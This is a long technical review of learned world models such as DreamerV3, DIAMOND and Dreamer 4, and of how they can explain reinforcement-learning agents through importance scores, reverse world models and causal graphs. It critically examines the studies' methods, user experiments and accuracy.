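DreamerV3's code consists of discrete variables, each with a fixed set of possible values. Other models turn a frame into a series of discrete tokens and predict them much as a language model predicts words. *Diffusion for World Modeling* (Alonso, Jelley and colleagues, 2024) explains that discrete codes help keep errors from building up over many steps, but can lose small details that would change what an agent does, such as a distant traffic light. The paper's own model, DIAMOND, predicts the pixels of the next frame directly. It starts from random noise and removes it in steps, guided by the latest frames and actions. A separate network predicts the reward and the end of the episode.

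After about two hours' worth of play in the Atari game Breakout, an agent trained in DIAMOND scored 132.5, compared with 31.0 for DreamerV3. Alonso and colleagues attribute the improvement in some games to better visual detail. In Bank Heist, however, DIAMOND scored 19.7 and DreamerV3 scored 649.0. These are agents' scores, so they measure the models' accuracy only indirectly.

In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) combine compression with noise removal. Their system, Dreamer 4, compresses each frame into a continuous code, and a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, predicts the next code in four passes. They trained it on 2,541 hours of people playing the building game Minecraft, then asked a person to carry out 16 tasks inside the model, such as building a wall or riding a boat. The player completed 14, compared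 with 5 in the large version of Oasis, an earlier model, and none in Lucid, another model.

For an explainer, this test is more informative than an agent's score, because the player can choose actions that nobody took in the recordings. The test is small, however, and the researchers selected the tasks. Oasis failed at construction tasks. After the player placed a few blocks, it filled in large structures that the player never built. The researchers call this autocompletion and think it happens because the model learned the game's rules poorly. An explanation from such a model would attribute a whole building to the few blocks the player placed.

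Dreamer 4 is close to a wider group of models that generate video in response to a user's controls. Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interactive Video World Modeling*, describe what these models have in common with the formula

oₜ₊₁ ~ p(oₜ₊₁ | Hₜ, aₜ, cₜ)

where o is a frame, H is the history of frames and controls, a is the current action, and c is any extra instruction, such as a text prompt. Google's Genie models can produce minutes of video at up to 24 frames per second. But Genie 3 accepts only camera movements and one general "interact" button, as Hafner and colleagues note, so it can't simulate most of the actions of a Minecraft agent. *Infinite-World* (2026) adds that outside researchers have no access to the details of Genie 3's training and architecture.

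Memory remains a weakness of interactive video models. According to *Matrix-Game 3.0* (2026), no existing method combined long memory, high resolution and real-time speed. *Matrix-Game 3.5* (2026) still lists accurate recall across different views and keeping moving characters recognisable among the things that are hard to achieve together in real time. An explainer usually does not need to run in real time, so it could give up some speed for better memory. A harder problem for explanations is that many of these models update only what is in view, as Liu and colleagues point out. If a robot turns away from a pan on a lit stove, the food in such a model may stop cooking until the robot looks back, in which case the model could not explain why the food burned.

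### What an explainer needs

A world model used for training is good enough if the resulting agent acts well in the real environment. By that standard, the Doom model at τ = 1.15 was a success, although it failed to track the number of monsters. An explainer needs a more accurate model because it makes claims about what would have happened.

An explainer can run a policy in a world model only if the model's predictions are in the form the policy takes as input. The Doom controller and DreamerV3's policy take their own model's codes and memory as input, so they can run inside it directly. An agent that someone else trained on camera images needs images with the size and timing it was trained on. DreamerV3's decoder can produce images, but its own policy never uses them, and another agent might react to a blur that a person would not notice. DIAMOND needs no decoding step because it predicts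 frames, and Alonso and colleagues describe it as a drop-in substitute for the environment. Some models predict only an abstract representation of the future, which is of little use to an image-based policy or a user.

The model must also be accurate for actions that the agent rarely chooses. This depends on coverage, which is how well the training data represent the relevant states and actions. Random play includes every action but seldom gets far. With five possible actions, a random agent performs any particular sequence of ten about once in 9.8 million attempts. A skilled agent gets further but rarely tries alternatives. If it takes an unfavoured action 1% of the time, 10,000 recorded steps contain about 100 examples of that action, spread over many states. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND use data from throughout training, which include both clumsy and skilled behaviour, but an explainer who receives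 only a finished agent may not have such data.

Recordings of a skilled agent also make it easy for a model to ignore the action. If the agent always opens the door when it has the key and is standing in front of the door, a model can predict an open door from the position and the key alone. A model that does this will predict an open door even if the explainer makes the agent turn away. Hafner and colleagues guard against a related error by hiding the agent's current task from the part of Dreamer 4 that predicts frames. Otherwise, the model could predict the future from what the agent was trying to do instead of what it did.

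Missing action labels are a smaller obstacle. When Dreamer 4 received the actions for only 100 of its 2,541 hours of training video, it kept 85% of the benefit of having all the actions by one measure of image similarity and 100% by another. When it received no actions from two of the game's three worlds, it still kept 76% and 80% of the benefit in those worlds by the same two measures. An explainer could therefore supplement a small set of complete logs with video that has no recorded actions.

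Users often ask about things that don't affect the reward, such as whether a drone left its region or what colour a pallet was. A model that predicts only reward and other quantities useful for planning is not trained to keep such features. MuZero is an example, according to Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*. Training a model to reconstruct the frame helps, and Hafner and colleagues found that DreamerV3's performance depended more on this than on predicting rewards and values. But reconstruction favours whatever covers many pixels. A key of 3 × 3 pixels takes up about 0.2% of a 64 × 64 frame, so a decoder that leaves it out loses very little accuracy. Ha and Schmidhuber's vision model, V, reproduced the brick pattern on the walls in Doom but lost road tiles that mattered in the racing game. The same limit applies to a reverse world model, which works back from an action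 to a state in which the agent would choose it. Such a model can generate a pallet of another colour only if its states include colour.

If developers know in advance what users will ask, they can label some recorded frames with the answer and train an extra output to predict it. HXP can also use this output to test its predicate directly in each predicted state.

Importance scores depend on probabilities, so the model's randomness has to match the environment's. The best temperature for training the Doom controller, τ = 1.15, is a poor choice here because it raises a 10% chance of a shot to 13%. An explainer would do better to use τ = 1, which leaves the learned probabilities unchanged, and check those probabilities against the recordings. DreamerV3 mixes 1% of a uniform distribution into its code probabilities, mainly to stabilise training. This keeps the model from treating any code value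 as impossible, but it does not make the probabilities correct.

The choice of recordings can distort these probabilities too. Suppose a door jams one time in three, and someone trains a model only on runs in which the agent reached the goal. In those runs the door almost always opened, so the model will predict that it opens. To avoid this bias, Hafner and colleagues train Dreamer 4's predictions on sequences drawn evenly from all the recordings, and select the successful ones only when teaching the agent what to imitate.

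Finally, simulated episodes must end when real ones would. M predicts a probability of death at each step, but the simulated game ends only if that probability exceeds 50%. Ha and Schmidhuber found this more stable than drawing the outcome at random, since death is unlikely at any given step. But the rule can hide a serious danger from an explainer. Suppose an action leads to a place where the agent dies with probability 0.03 at each step. The agent's chance of surviving 20 steps is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%. Under the 50% rule, the simulated agent always survives, so the action looks risk-free. An explainer can correct this without retraining M by ending the episode at each step with the predicted probability.

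The table compares four of the designs on these points.

| What the explainer needs | V and M (2018) | DreamerV3 | DIAMOND | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input the policy can use | Codes for its own controller; images from the decoder | Codes for its own policy; images from the decoder | Images | Codes for its own policy; images from the decoder |
| Accuracy for rare actions | All actions, but mostly in states that random play reaches | Data from the agent's whole training | Data from the agent's whole training | Varied human play; 14 of 16 tasks completed |
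| Features without effect on reward | Large ones survive compression better than small ones | Same risk, though the model also learns to redraw frames | No compression to lose them | Some inventory items blur or change |
| Matching randomness | Yes in principle, at τ = 1 | Yes in principle | Yes in principle | Yes in principle, and trained on unselected runs |
| Correct endings | Predicted, but with a 50% cut-off | Predicted as a probability | Predicted by a separate network | Needs an added predictor |

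For an agent that acts on images, DIAMOND fits the list best in theory, but it uses only a limited number of past frames, so it can lose information about anything that has been out of view for longer. Dreamer 4 has a longer memory, but it covers only 9.6 seconds.

Computing time also limits which model an explainer can use. Dreamer 4 generates 21 frames per second on a single high-end processor, and Minecraft runs at 20. A thousand ten-second rollouts, run one after another, would therefore take about 2.6 hours. Comparing an action with four alternatives, using a thousand rollouts for each, would take about 13 hours. That is practical for one puzzling decision, but scoring all 1,200 steps of a one-minute run this way would take almost two years.

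## Measuring the importance of states inside a learned model

Ha and Schmidhuber used their world model to train an agent. Sakai and colleagues built on the idea to explain one. They wanted a robot to describe its route to a goal with as little information as possible, and they first wrote this as an optimisation problem. The task is to find the smallest set E of state-action pairs for which

P(reaching the goal | E) > α

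where α is the level of understanding the user needs. They found no clear way to calculate this probability, which depends on what the user already knows. Their method therefore looks for states on the agent's route that are hard to bypass, then drops those that the user already understands.

Both steps use a learned world model. In the key-door grid, this is a simple recurrent network that takes the state's five features and the action and outputs probabilities for the features at the next step. The world model learned alongside the policy, a deep Q-network (a neural network trained by Q-learning), until the errors of both levelled off.

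### Counting how often the agent comes back

To score a state s_f on the agent's best path, the program does the following in the model:

1. It starts in s_f and takes several random actions, leaving out any that would change nothing or end the episode.
2. It then follows the policy, with the model predicting each next state.
3. It stops when the agent either returns to s_f or reaches the goal.
4. It repeats this many times and computes

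I(s_f, π) = trials in which the agent returned to s_f / all trials

Suppose the agent has the key and stands in front of the closed door. Wherever the random actions take it, it has to come back to this state to open the door, so the score should be 1. In the middle of an open room, it can often reach the goal without crossing the same square in the same direction again, so the score is lower. This method scores states, and the outcome is always reaching the goal, whereas HXP, the method of Saulières and colleagues, scores actions against an outcome the user chooses.

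The number of random actions affects the result. After a single random action, such as a left turn, the policy would often turn the agent right again, so almost any state would look important. Several random actions take the agent far enough away to use another route if there is one. Sakai and colleagues do not report how many random actions they used or how many trials they ran.

### Reading the score as a causal effect

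Sakai and colleagues interpret the score as an approximate average causal effect, which compares the average outcome under two interventions. If the variable "allow" is 1, the agent may take its best action in s_f. If it is 0, the agent may not. The effect on reaching the goal is

ACE = P(Goal = 1 | π, s_f, do(allow = 1)) − P(Goal = 1 | π, s_f, do(allow = 0))

The do(·) notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and means setting the variable instead of observing it. The researchers take the first probability to be 1, because a well-trained agent reaches the goal when nothing stops it. The effect is then 1 minus the probability of reaching the goal without the best action in s_f.

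The causal effect equals the return probability if every trial ends at s_f or at the goal, and if an agent that returns to s_f without its best action always fails. Neither condition has to hold. For example, if 60 of 100 trials return to s_f, 30 reach the goal and 10 get stuck elsewhere, the return probability is 0.6, but the causal effect is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7.

Treating every return as a failure can also make a state seem necessary when the agent visits it only out of habit. Suppose the door is unlocked, but the agent always fetches the key because the door was locked throughout its training. After the random actions, the agent walks back to the key, so the state in front of the key gets a high score, even though the agent could have reached the goal without the key. Sakai and colleagues define an important element as one that is absolutely necessary for reaching the goal, so the score would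 be misleading even with a perfect model.

With a learned model, the causal reading also depends on the training data. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) points out that a model of recorded outcomes does not necessarily predict the results of interventions. The records must include enough examples of the relevant actions, and we need a sound argument that the outcomes reflect the actions' effects. That argument is easy to make in the grid, where the agent based its actions on the same five features that the model receives. It is harder to make with hospital records, because a doctor may have chosen a dose for a reason that nobody wrote down.

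### Choosing what to tell the user

The program turns the scores into subgoals with a threshold, ε:

S = {(s_t, a_t) : I(s_t, π) > ε and I(s_{t+1}, π) < ε}

It selects a state and its action if the state scores above the threshold and the next state scores below it. When several neighbouring states have high scores, as happens around a door, it keeps only the last one.

Sakai and colleagues set ε to the average score along the path. They set the goal's score to 0 because a return to the goal is undefined. The program therefore finds at least one subgoal on any path with a positive score. For example, if the scores on a short path were 0.02, 0.05, 0.03 and 0, the average would be 0.025, and the third state would become a subgoal even though the agent returned to it in only 3% of trials.

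The program picks which subgoal to present by comparing the agent's route with the user's. The user supplies a sequence of actions that they wrongly believe will reach the goal. The program runs those actions in the world model, removes every subgoal they reach, and presents the earliest one left. In the researchers' example, the user was wrong about where the door was. The user's plan reached the key but missed the door and the goal, so the program presented "pass through door" as the explanation.

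The comparison requires an exact match between state-action pairs. If the user plans to take the key from the left and the agent takes it from the right, the pairs differ, and the program would tell the user to get the key even though they already planned to. Sakai and colleagues also concede that in real problems nobody knows the precise sequence of actions a user has in mind.

### Results in the grid and with 60 people

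The best path in the test grid took 20 steps. The scores were high around step 7, when the agent gets the key; steps 14 to 16, when it passes through the door; and step 20, when it reaches the goal. The program selected these three events as subgoals.

To test whether the subgoals were useful, the researchers gave an untrained agent an extra reward of up to 0.5 for reaching each of the first two. They counted how many episodes the agent needed to learn the best path, then did the same with the rewards placed at two random points on that path. They ran the training ten times for each choice of points. The agent learned significantly faster with the derived subgoals than with random pairs that contained neither of them. When a random pair contained one of them, the difference was not significant, but with only ten runs, this does not show that the two choices were equally good.

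The researchers also varied the number of subgoals. The first and second subgoals each made learning significantly faster, but further ones made little difference. They conclude that the method finds the minimum needed to understand the route. The result supports this for a learning program, but people might need more or fewer subgoals.

Sixty people aged 16 to 54 then rated explanations for three grids. They saw only the 3 × 3 block of squares in front of the agent and did not know where the key and door were. For each grid, they received the whole path, the subgoals or randomly chosen steps. They rated on a five-point scale whether they could predict the route, whether the explanation was succinct, and how good it was overall.

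The subgoals beat the random steps on all three ratings and beat the whole path on succinctness. But they scored only 3.38 for predicting the route, and many participants seemed to want more detail. Sakai and colleagues therefore recommend showing the whole path to users who want to understand the entire process. Overall ratings correlated strongly with how well people could predict the route (r = 0.74) and hardly at all with succinctness (r = 0.08). Succinctness helped only when people could already follow the route. Among explanations rated 4 or 5 for predictability, the average overall score was 4.07 for those that people found succinct and 3.23 for the others.

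In a second experiment, participants had to understand why the agent chose its next action. They saw either all the subgoals missing from the user's plan or only the first. Both versions scored above 4 for understanding, and only the succinctness ratings differed significantly. Opinions of the shorter version varied more, apparently because some people also wanted to know what would happen after the agent got the key.

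The researchers had told everyone beforehand that the agent must get the key and then pass through the door. The participants therefore already knew which events mattered, and the subgoals mainly showed them where these would happen. We can't tell from this study whether people would recognise a wrong subgoal if the model produced one.

### Problems with counting returns

Random actions may lead to states that the model's training data barely cover. This may not have mattered in the experiment, because a policy that is still learning explores a small grid thoroughly, but it would matter for a model trained only on a skilled agent's runs. If such a model wrongly let the agent walk through the wall in 20% of trials, the score of the state in front of the door would fall from 1 to 0.8, and the explanation would understate how much the agent depends on the door.

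Training the model on random behaviour can cause errors at the bottleneck itself. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) gives the example of an agent that must cross a plane through a small gap in a wall, where the wind is complex. Starting with data from a random policy, the paper's algorithm had to concentrate further training on the gap to make the model accurate there. An explainer needs accurate predictions both at the gap and wherever random actions lead.

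When observations are continuous, a robot almost never returns to exactly the same state, so every score would be 0. Adding a step counter to the grid's state would have the same effect. Sakai and colleagues suggested learning a discrete model from continuous observations but did not test this. Sakai and Nagai's 2023 follow-up, *Estimation of User's World Model Using Graph2vec*, still assumed discrete states and left the conversion for real robots to other work.

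Another option is to count a return when the agent comes close enough to s_f. This is difficult in a model like Dreamer's, whose memory also reflects the detour the agent has just taken. Schiewer, Subramoney and Wiskott (2024), in *Exploring the limits of Hierarchical World Models in Reinforcement Learning*, note that the internal states of such models can be hard to tell apart by distance, and suspect that states representing similar situations are not always close together. Decoding the states and comparing the observations worked slightly better in their simpler environments.

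The algorithm also may never finish, because its loop, as printed, ends only at s_f or the goal. If the model predicts a cycle, such as two squares that lead to each other under the policy, the program runs forever. *StateCraft* (2026) uses an estimated transition model in which every unobserved transition leads back to the state it started from. There, a deterministic policy that chose an unobserved action would repeat it endlessly. *StateCraft* limits each simulated run to 300 steps, and a similar limit would stop Sakai's loop. To match the causal effect, the unfinished trials should count as failures to reach the goal and raise the score.

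A smaller error in the printed loop is that it doesn't check whether the random actions have already brought the agent back to s_f. Suppose the program takes two random actions in front of the closed door, with free squares on both sides. The agent first turns left or right, and then has a one-in-three chance of turning back. If it does, the policy would then open the door, and the loop would count the trial as a success without a return to s_f. The score would be about 0.67 instead of 1. Checking the state before following the policy would fix this.

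Some environments offer few chances to return to any state. On a motorway, a car that passes an interchange can't drive back, so all the scores are low, even though choosing the right exit matters. For such cases, Sakai and colleagues propose a score based on reward:

E[reward | do(allow = 1)] − E[reward | do(allow = 0)]

The score would be high at the interchange if the agent would lose much of its reward by missing the exit. Sakai and colleagues did not test this version. It would require a way to calculate reward during the simulated run, since their network predicts only the next state.

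Computing time is another constraint. A path of 20 states, with 1,000 trials per state and 30 predictions per trial, requires 600,000 predictions. Sakai and colleagues note that the trials can run in parallel because none of them uses the real environment.

### Missing comparison with the true grid

Sakai and colleagues state that their method assumes an accurate world model, and that a poorly trained one will give wrong scores even if the policy is good. But they do not compare their learned model's scores with those from the true grid. This would have been easy, because the same program could call the grid's own transition function instead of the network.

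In the extra-reward tests, subgoals from the learned model helped a new agent learn, so the model probably located the bottlenecks correctly. This evidence is indirect and does not validate the scores themselves, because a door state with a true score of 1 would probably remain a subgoal even if the model gave it 0.7.

*Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) includes the kind of check missing here, a "model-adequacy test" in which researchers change a state, run both the model and a simulator from it, and compare the results. In *DREAMSTEER* (2026), which uses a world model to choose between a robot's possible actions, researchers scored short real video clips and the model's predictions for the same actions. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.66, which the researchers consider sufficient for ranking actions, but one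 set accounts for only about 44% of the variation in the other.

*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) compares pairs of actions that led to different real outcomes. When the predicted difference was largest, a method that valued the predicted next states ranked the successful action higher in 85% of pairs, compared with 76% for a Q-network. These figures come from work on training agents rather than explaining them, and they don't measure how accurate a return probability would be.

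### Would a coarser model help?

Sakai and colleagues suggest that a hierarchical world model, which describes the environment at several levels of detail, could solve the accuracy problem. Taking the key from the left and taking it from the right are different actions at a detailed level, but both are "take the key" at a coarser one. If the detailed model lacks information, the explainer would switch to the coarser model.

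Grouping states should help somewhat. If a log contains ten examples of taking the key from each of three sides, the coarser model has 30 examples of one action. *Multi Time Scale World Models* (2023) argues that abstract representations should make accurate long-term prediction simpler. But grouping states doesn't provide evidence about events missing from the log.

A coarser model also changes what the score measures, so it would not give a more reliable estimate of the original score. Suppose the state records only which room the agent is in, whether it has the key and whether the door is open. The agent can then walk around the first room without leaving its state, so the program can't count how often it returns.

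Schiewer and colleagues found that a coarser level can introduce errors of its own. They built a two-level model whose upper level covers several steps at a time and compresses each sequence of actions into an abstract action. The system did not outperform existing methods. The main problem was that the upper-level agent could choose abstract actions with little or no support in the data, for which the model made wrong predictions. An explainer who picked abstract actions at random could have the same problem. Grouping the sequences into a fixed set of abstract actions guarantees at least one example of each, but it generally performed poorly, perhaps because it made outcomes at the upper level more random.

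*A Step Toward World Models* (2025), a survey of models for robots, adds that hierarchical models are more complex, need more computation to run and are harder to train. Deciding which subtasks belong at which level is also difficult. Sakai and colleagues did not build a hierarchical model, so their proposed remedy is still untested for importance scores.

### Later work

No later explanation method seems to compute return probabilities in a learned model and check them against the true environment. Sakai and Nagai's follow-up instead estimates what the user believes about the environment from a question such as why the agent does not take the key in a certain state. The program represents each possible arrangement of key and door as a graph of states, converts the graphs into vectors, and looks for an arrangement in which the user's suggestion would make sense. The program ranked the best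 match first in 35 of 100 trials, compared with 6 for a random order. Sakai and Nagai do not distinguish between the world model and the environment, so their results don't address model errors.

Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2022), in *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, also look for intermediate goals. Their method groups states that the policy is likely to connect, then selects states that lie on many of the likely paths out of each group. In a grid of four rooms, it selected the doors. In a user study with a small version of Pac-Man, people were better at telling whether an agent was trying to eat food or hunt a ghost when they had these explanations than when they had ones based on decision rules. The method does not learn a world model. It assumes that the probabilities of moving between states under the policy are available. Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023), in *Explainable Reinforcement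 Learning via a Causal World Model*, use a learned model to produce causal chains, and Singh and colleagues use one to produce alternative states, but neither scores the importance of states.

A related score has come from research on training agents. *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) measures how much an agent's action can affect an object j in the next state:

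C_j(s) = average over actions a of D_KL( P(S'_j | s, a) ‖ P(S'_j | s) )

Here D_KL measures how much the predicted outcome of one action differs from the outcome averaged over all actions. The score is 0 for a key on the other side of the room and positive for a key the agent could pick up now. *Causal Action Influence Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2024) computes the same score with a learned transition model and uses it to generate extra training data. The calculation looks only one step ahead, so errors can't build up as they do in a rollout. But the score measures the agent's control over an object, not the object's importance for the goal, so a ball the agent can push around for no reward could score as highly as the key.

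## Generating alternative states and causal chains from a learned model

A user who asks "why not the other action?" may want to know what would have made the agent choose it, or what the agent's own choice was leading to. An importance score answers neither question. Singh and colleagues generate a picture of a state in which the agent should have taken the action the user wanted. Yu and colleagues trace an action's effects from variable to variable until they reach a reward. Both methods use a model learned from the agent's experience, so errors in the model can produce an incorrect picture or a false causal link.

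### Working backwards from the user's action

Suppose the agent in the key-door grid is at the closed door without the key, and a user asks why it doesn't open the door. An ordinary world model, or forward model, can only predict that the door would stay shut.

Singh and colleagues add a second network, the reverse world model, to DreamerV3. It estimates p(s|s',a), the probability of each earlier state s given the later state s' and the action a between them. The probable earlier state serves as the explanation. For example, if the door is open after the door action, the earlier state was probably one with a closed door and the key in the agent's hand.

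The reverse model needs no new data. DreamerV3 keeps its recorded frames and actions in a replay buffer and learns from short stretches of them. To train the reverse model, the program does the following:

1. It copies a stretch and removes the rewards and the signals that mark the end of an episode.
2. It reverses the order of the frames.
3. It shifts the actions by one place, so that each frame sits beside the action that led to it.
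4. It trains the network to predict the code of the preceding frame, and a decoder to turn that code into an image.

The two models train side by side and have 25 million parameters each. The user sees the decoded image next to the frame the agent actually saw.

The training objective makes no reference to the agent's preferences. They enter only through the recordings, as Bayes' rule shows:

p(s|s',a) ∝ p(s'|s,a) · π(a|s) · d(s)

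Here d(s) is how often state s occurs in the recordings, and π(a|s) is how often the agent took action a there. States where the agent often took the requested action therefore get a higher probability. But the recordings also include clumsy behaviour from early in training, so this π is a blend of old and new policies.

It also matters which later state the explainer starts from. Singh and colleagues treat this state as implied by the user's action, and their diagram takes it from the forward model. In the key-door grid, the forward model predicts a closed door and no key. Only a state with the same closed door and no key can precede that, so an accurate reverse model would return the state the agent was already in rather than an alternative. The pallet example has the same problem, because a pallet that is red after the robot lifts it was red before. To learn that the agent needed the key,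 the explainer has to start from the outcome the user wanted, an open door.

### A study with 70 people

Singh and colleagues tested their pictures in a modified version of Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The agent gathers ingredients on a 15 × 15 grid and makes coffee. The recipes include lava and milk straight from a cow, so that participants couldn't rely on common sense. The researchers trained four agents in fixed environments, then changed the environments and recorded how the agents failed.

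Seventy people, recruited online and randomly assigned to two groups, watched a video of each failure and saw four snapshots from it, one from the moment the agent left the best route and three from random moments. The 37 people in the explanation group also saw the reverse model's image beside each snapshot. Participants then chose one of four objects and one of four verb phrases to describe what had gone wrong. A random guess would be right one time in 16, or about 6%.

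| Change to the environment | Correct with explanation | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a non-essential object | 27.03% | 3.03% |
| Moving an essential object | 86.49% | 33.33% |
| Obstructing an essential object | 62.16% | 27.27% |
| Removing an essential object | 83.78% | 42.42% |
| All four tasks | 64.86% | 26.52% |

The difference was statistically significant in every task. The overall test is less reliable than the separate tests because it treats the 280 answers as independent, even though each person gave four.

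The first task was the hardest. Only 10 of 37 people found the cause with the pictures, and 1 of 33 without them. People may not look for the cause of a failure in an object that the recipe doesn't use. Explanations are also most needed in such cases, because nobody could infer from the recipe that the agent depends on the object.

The explanation group was more satisfied (p ≈ 0.004), trusted the system more (p ≈ 0.03) and reported a lower mental workload (p ≈ 0.0001). Both groups took about the same time, 3.55 minutes per task with explanations and 3.68 without. The higher trust is hard to interpret because every agent the participants saw had failed. It is an improvement only if the agents or the pictures deserved more trust, which the study did not measure.

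### Useful pictures and correct pictures

Singh and colleagues deliberately overfitted the agents so that they would fail in a simple environment. Agents trained in varied kitchens might have coped with the changes. But overfitting also made the reverse model's task unusually easy, because each model had learned from a single arrangement of objects and could hardly generate any other. If the stove was missing from a snapshot, the generated image would probably show it in its usual place, and participants could find the cause by comparing the two images. In a home where people often move things, many different scenes could precede the same outcome. The model might then generate one that differs from the real scene in ways that don't matter to the agent.

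The control group saw no other explanation. A stored training frame from the same spot might have helped people as much as the generated image did. However, *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) compared generated game states with real ones chosen for their similarity to the current state, and the generated states helped people identify a flawed agent while the real ones confused them. That result might not hold for the coffee tasks, because a good match would be easier to find in a kitchen that never changes than in a busy game.

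An explanation method can outperform its alternatives and still be only slightly better than guessing. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (2022) tested three ways of choosing the states from which people watch an agent act. With the best method, people identified the agent's behaviour 36.38% of the time, which was significantly better than with the other two. Random guessing would have achieved 33.3%.

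Even a fair comparison of this kind would measure only whether the pictures help people, and a helpful picture can be wrong. *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2019) defines a counterfactual state as a minimal change to the current state after which the policy chooses the other action. A generated picture can fail this definition without anyone noticing. The policy might still choose its original action in the pictured state, or the picture might change five things when one would have been enough, leading the user to make unnecessary changes.

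The explainer can easily test for the first of these failures by giving the generated state to the policy and checking whether it chooses the requested action. Singh and colleagues showed people 16 generated images, four for each task, so the test would have taken 16 queries and no simulator, but they do not report running it. DreamerV3 complicates the test slightly because the policy's choice depends on its memory as well as the current image. The explainer could keep the memory from the real run, in which the agent has already seen the altered kitchen, or build a new one from a sequence of generated frames, and the policy might choose differently in the two cases.

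*GANterfactual-RL* (2023) tested whether its generated states changed the agent's action as intended. They did in 46% to 70% of cases, depending on the agent, with five or six actions to choose from. The method from *Counterfactual State Explanations* succeeded in only 17% to 28% of cases. One likely reason is that its final step, which produces the pixels, did not ensure that the agent would take the requested action. The reverse world model does not ensure this either.

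Yet the method with the lower success rate helped people find a flawed agent, and *Counterfactual State Explanations* concluded that perfect fidelity may not be necessary for this. The two results come from different experiments, but together they suggest that pictures can be useful even if most of them fail the test. The 64.86% in the coffee study is therefore weak evidence that the pictures were correct.

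Passing the test would not be enough, because the policy might be reacting to a blur in the image. A stronger test is to rebuild the pictured scene and let the agent act in it. This takes a simulator in Crafter, but in a warehouse someone could swap the pallet. Singh and colleagues hope users will learn to control agents by changing the agents' surroundings in this way, but they did not test whether participants could.

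They also warn about states that the agent rarely visits. The reverse model learns from the same data as the agent, so its pictures resemble what the agent met in training. They consider this an advantage because the pictures reflect what the agent has learned to expect, but it also means the pictures can be only as good as that training. For states very different from the usual ones, they suggest making the agent explore more widely.

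Forgetting can make this worse, because a network that keeps learning can overwrite what it learned earlier. Singh and colleagues note that world models are especially likely to lose transitions that don't matter to the policy. If a user asks about an action that the agent abandoned early in training, the model may no longer predict its effects well, even if it once did.

### Learning which variables affect each other

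The causal world model of Yu and colleagues represents the environment as a graph, with arrows from the variables at one step to those they affect at the next. Yu and colleagues learn this graph from recorded transitions, whereas experts had to draw one by hand for an earlier method, the Action Influence Model.

The state must consist of named variables. One of their environments, Build-Marine, comes from the strategy game StarCraft II. The game's interface provides hundreds of variables, and the researchers kept six: the numbers of workers, marines, barracks and supply depots, the amount of money, and the game time. The agent can build a worker, a marine, a barracks or a supply depot, or it can build nothing. Each new marine earns a reward of 1.

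The program draws an arrow from an input uᵢ to an output vⱼ if the two are statistically dependent given all the other inputs. In effect, it compares moments that match in every other input and checks whether uᵢ still helps to predict vⱼ. For example, game time and the number of depots rise together because the agent keeps building. But if the other inputs, such as the current number of depots, the money and the action, are already known, time doesn't help to predict the number of depots at the next step, so the graph should have no arrow from time to depots. With seven inputs and six outputs, Build-Marine needs 42 of these tests.

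Yu and colleagues prove that this procedure finds the correct graph under two main assumptions: the outputs arise independently of each other given the inputs, and no two effects cancel out so exactly that the dependence disappears. The inputs must also include every variable that matters. The proof uses exact probabilities, but a real program has to estimate them from a limited sample. If an agent always builds the same thing in the same situation, the sample contains no differences for the tests to compare.

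### From an action to a reward

An arrow means that one variable can affect another, but some effects occur only under certain actions. The number of barracks affects the number of marines at the next step if the agent is building marines, but not if it is building depots. Yu and colleagues measure this with attention, in which a network learns how much weight to give each input.

Each output has its own network. It turns the action into a vector q, and each state variable has a learned vector kᵢ. The influence weight of a variable is

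αᵢ = exp(kᵢ·q) / (1 + Σ exp(kₘ·q))

where the sum covers all state variables with an arrow to this output. The action itself gets the weight 1 / (1 + Σ exp(kₘ·q)), so all the weights add up to 1. If kᵢ·q is 2 for barracks and 1 for money, their weights are 0.67 and 0.24, and the action's is 0.09. The network multiplies what each input contributes by its weight, adds the results, and turns the sum into a probability distribution for the output.

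The weights are an imperfect measure of influence. They depend only on the action, so they are the same whether the agent has a lot of money or almost none. They also multiply contributions of different sizes, so a variable with a small weight can still have a large effect.

To explain an action, the program does the following:

1. It simulates the most likely course of events for several steps, with the policy choosing every action after the first. If the agent really took the action, the program can use the recording instead.
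2. It draws a copy of the variables for each step and joins them with the arrows whose weights exceed a threshold under that step's action.
3. At the first step, it leaves out arrows into variables that the action doesn't affect.
4. It highlights every path from the starting state to the rewards the user is interested in.

In one example, the agent builds supply depots, increasing their number from 7 to 11. The number of barracks then grows from 1 to 6, and after four steps there are six marines and a reward of 6. The full explanation lists all these changes, while a shorter version includes only the starting state, the reward and the variables that directly cause it.

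According to Yu and colleagues, this chain shows that the agent builds depots to unlock barracks and to provide supplies for marines. The game requires only one depot before a player can build barracks, and this agent already had seven, so unlocking barracks can't explain why it built more. A path in the graph shows that one variable can affect another, but it doesn't show whether it did in a particular case.

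Comparing the action with an alternative tests this more directly. The program simulates both futures and, as in the method of van der Waa and colleagues, reports only the differences, in this case between the two short explanations. If the barracks multiply just as fast without new depots, the depots weren't needed for them. Both simulations follow the most likely course of events, so the comparison ignores chance rather than using the same random events in both futures. Yu and colleagues did not test whether such explanations help people.

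### How accurate the causal model is

Yu and colleagues tested whether their method recovers the right dependencies in an environment they built from known equations, with five state variables and four actions. Some variables rise together without affecting each other. Their method identified the dependencies under each action with 99.3% accuracy. Splitting the data by action and searching for a separate graph in each part reached 97.0%, and using attention without a causal graph reached 90.0%.

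Even a poor graph could score a high percentage here. With five variables at each step and four actions, there are 5 × 5 × 4 = 100 possible links, and the equations contain 26 of them. If the accuracy counts all 100, a graph with no links would score 74%. The percentages also measure only whether the links are right, not how well the model predicts the next state.

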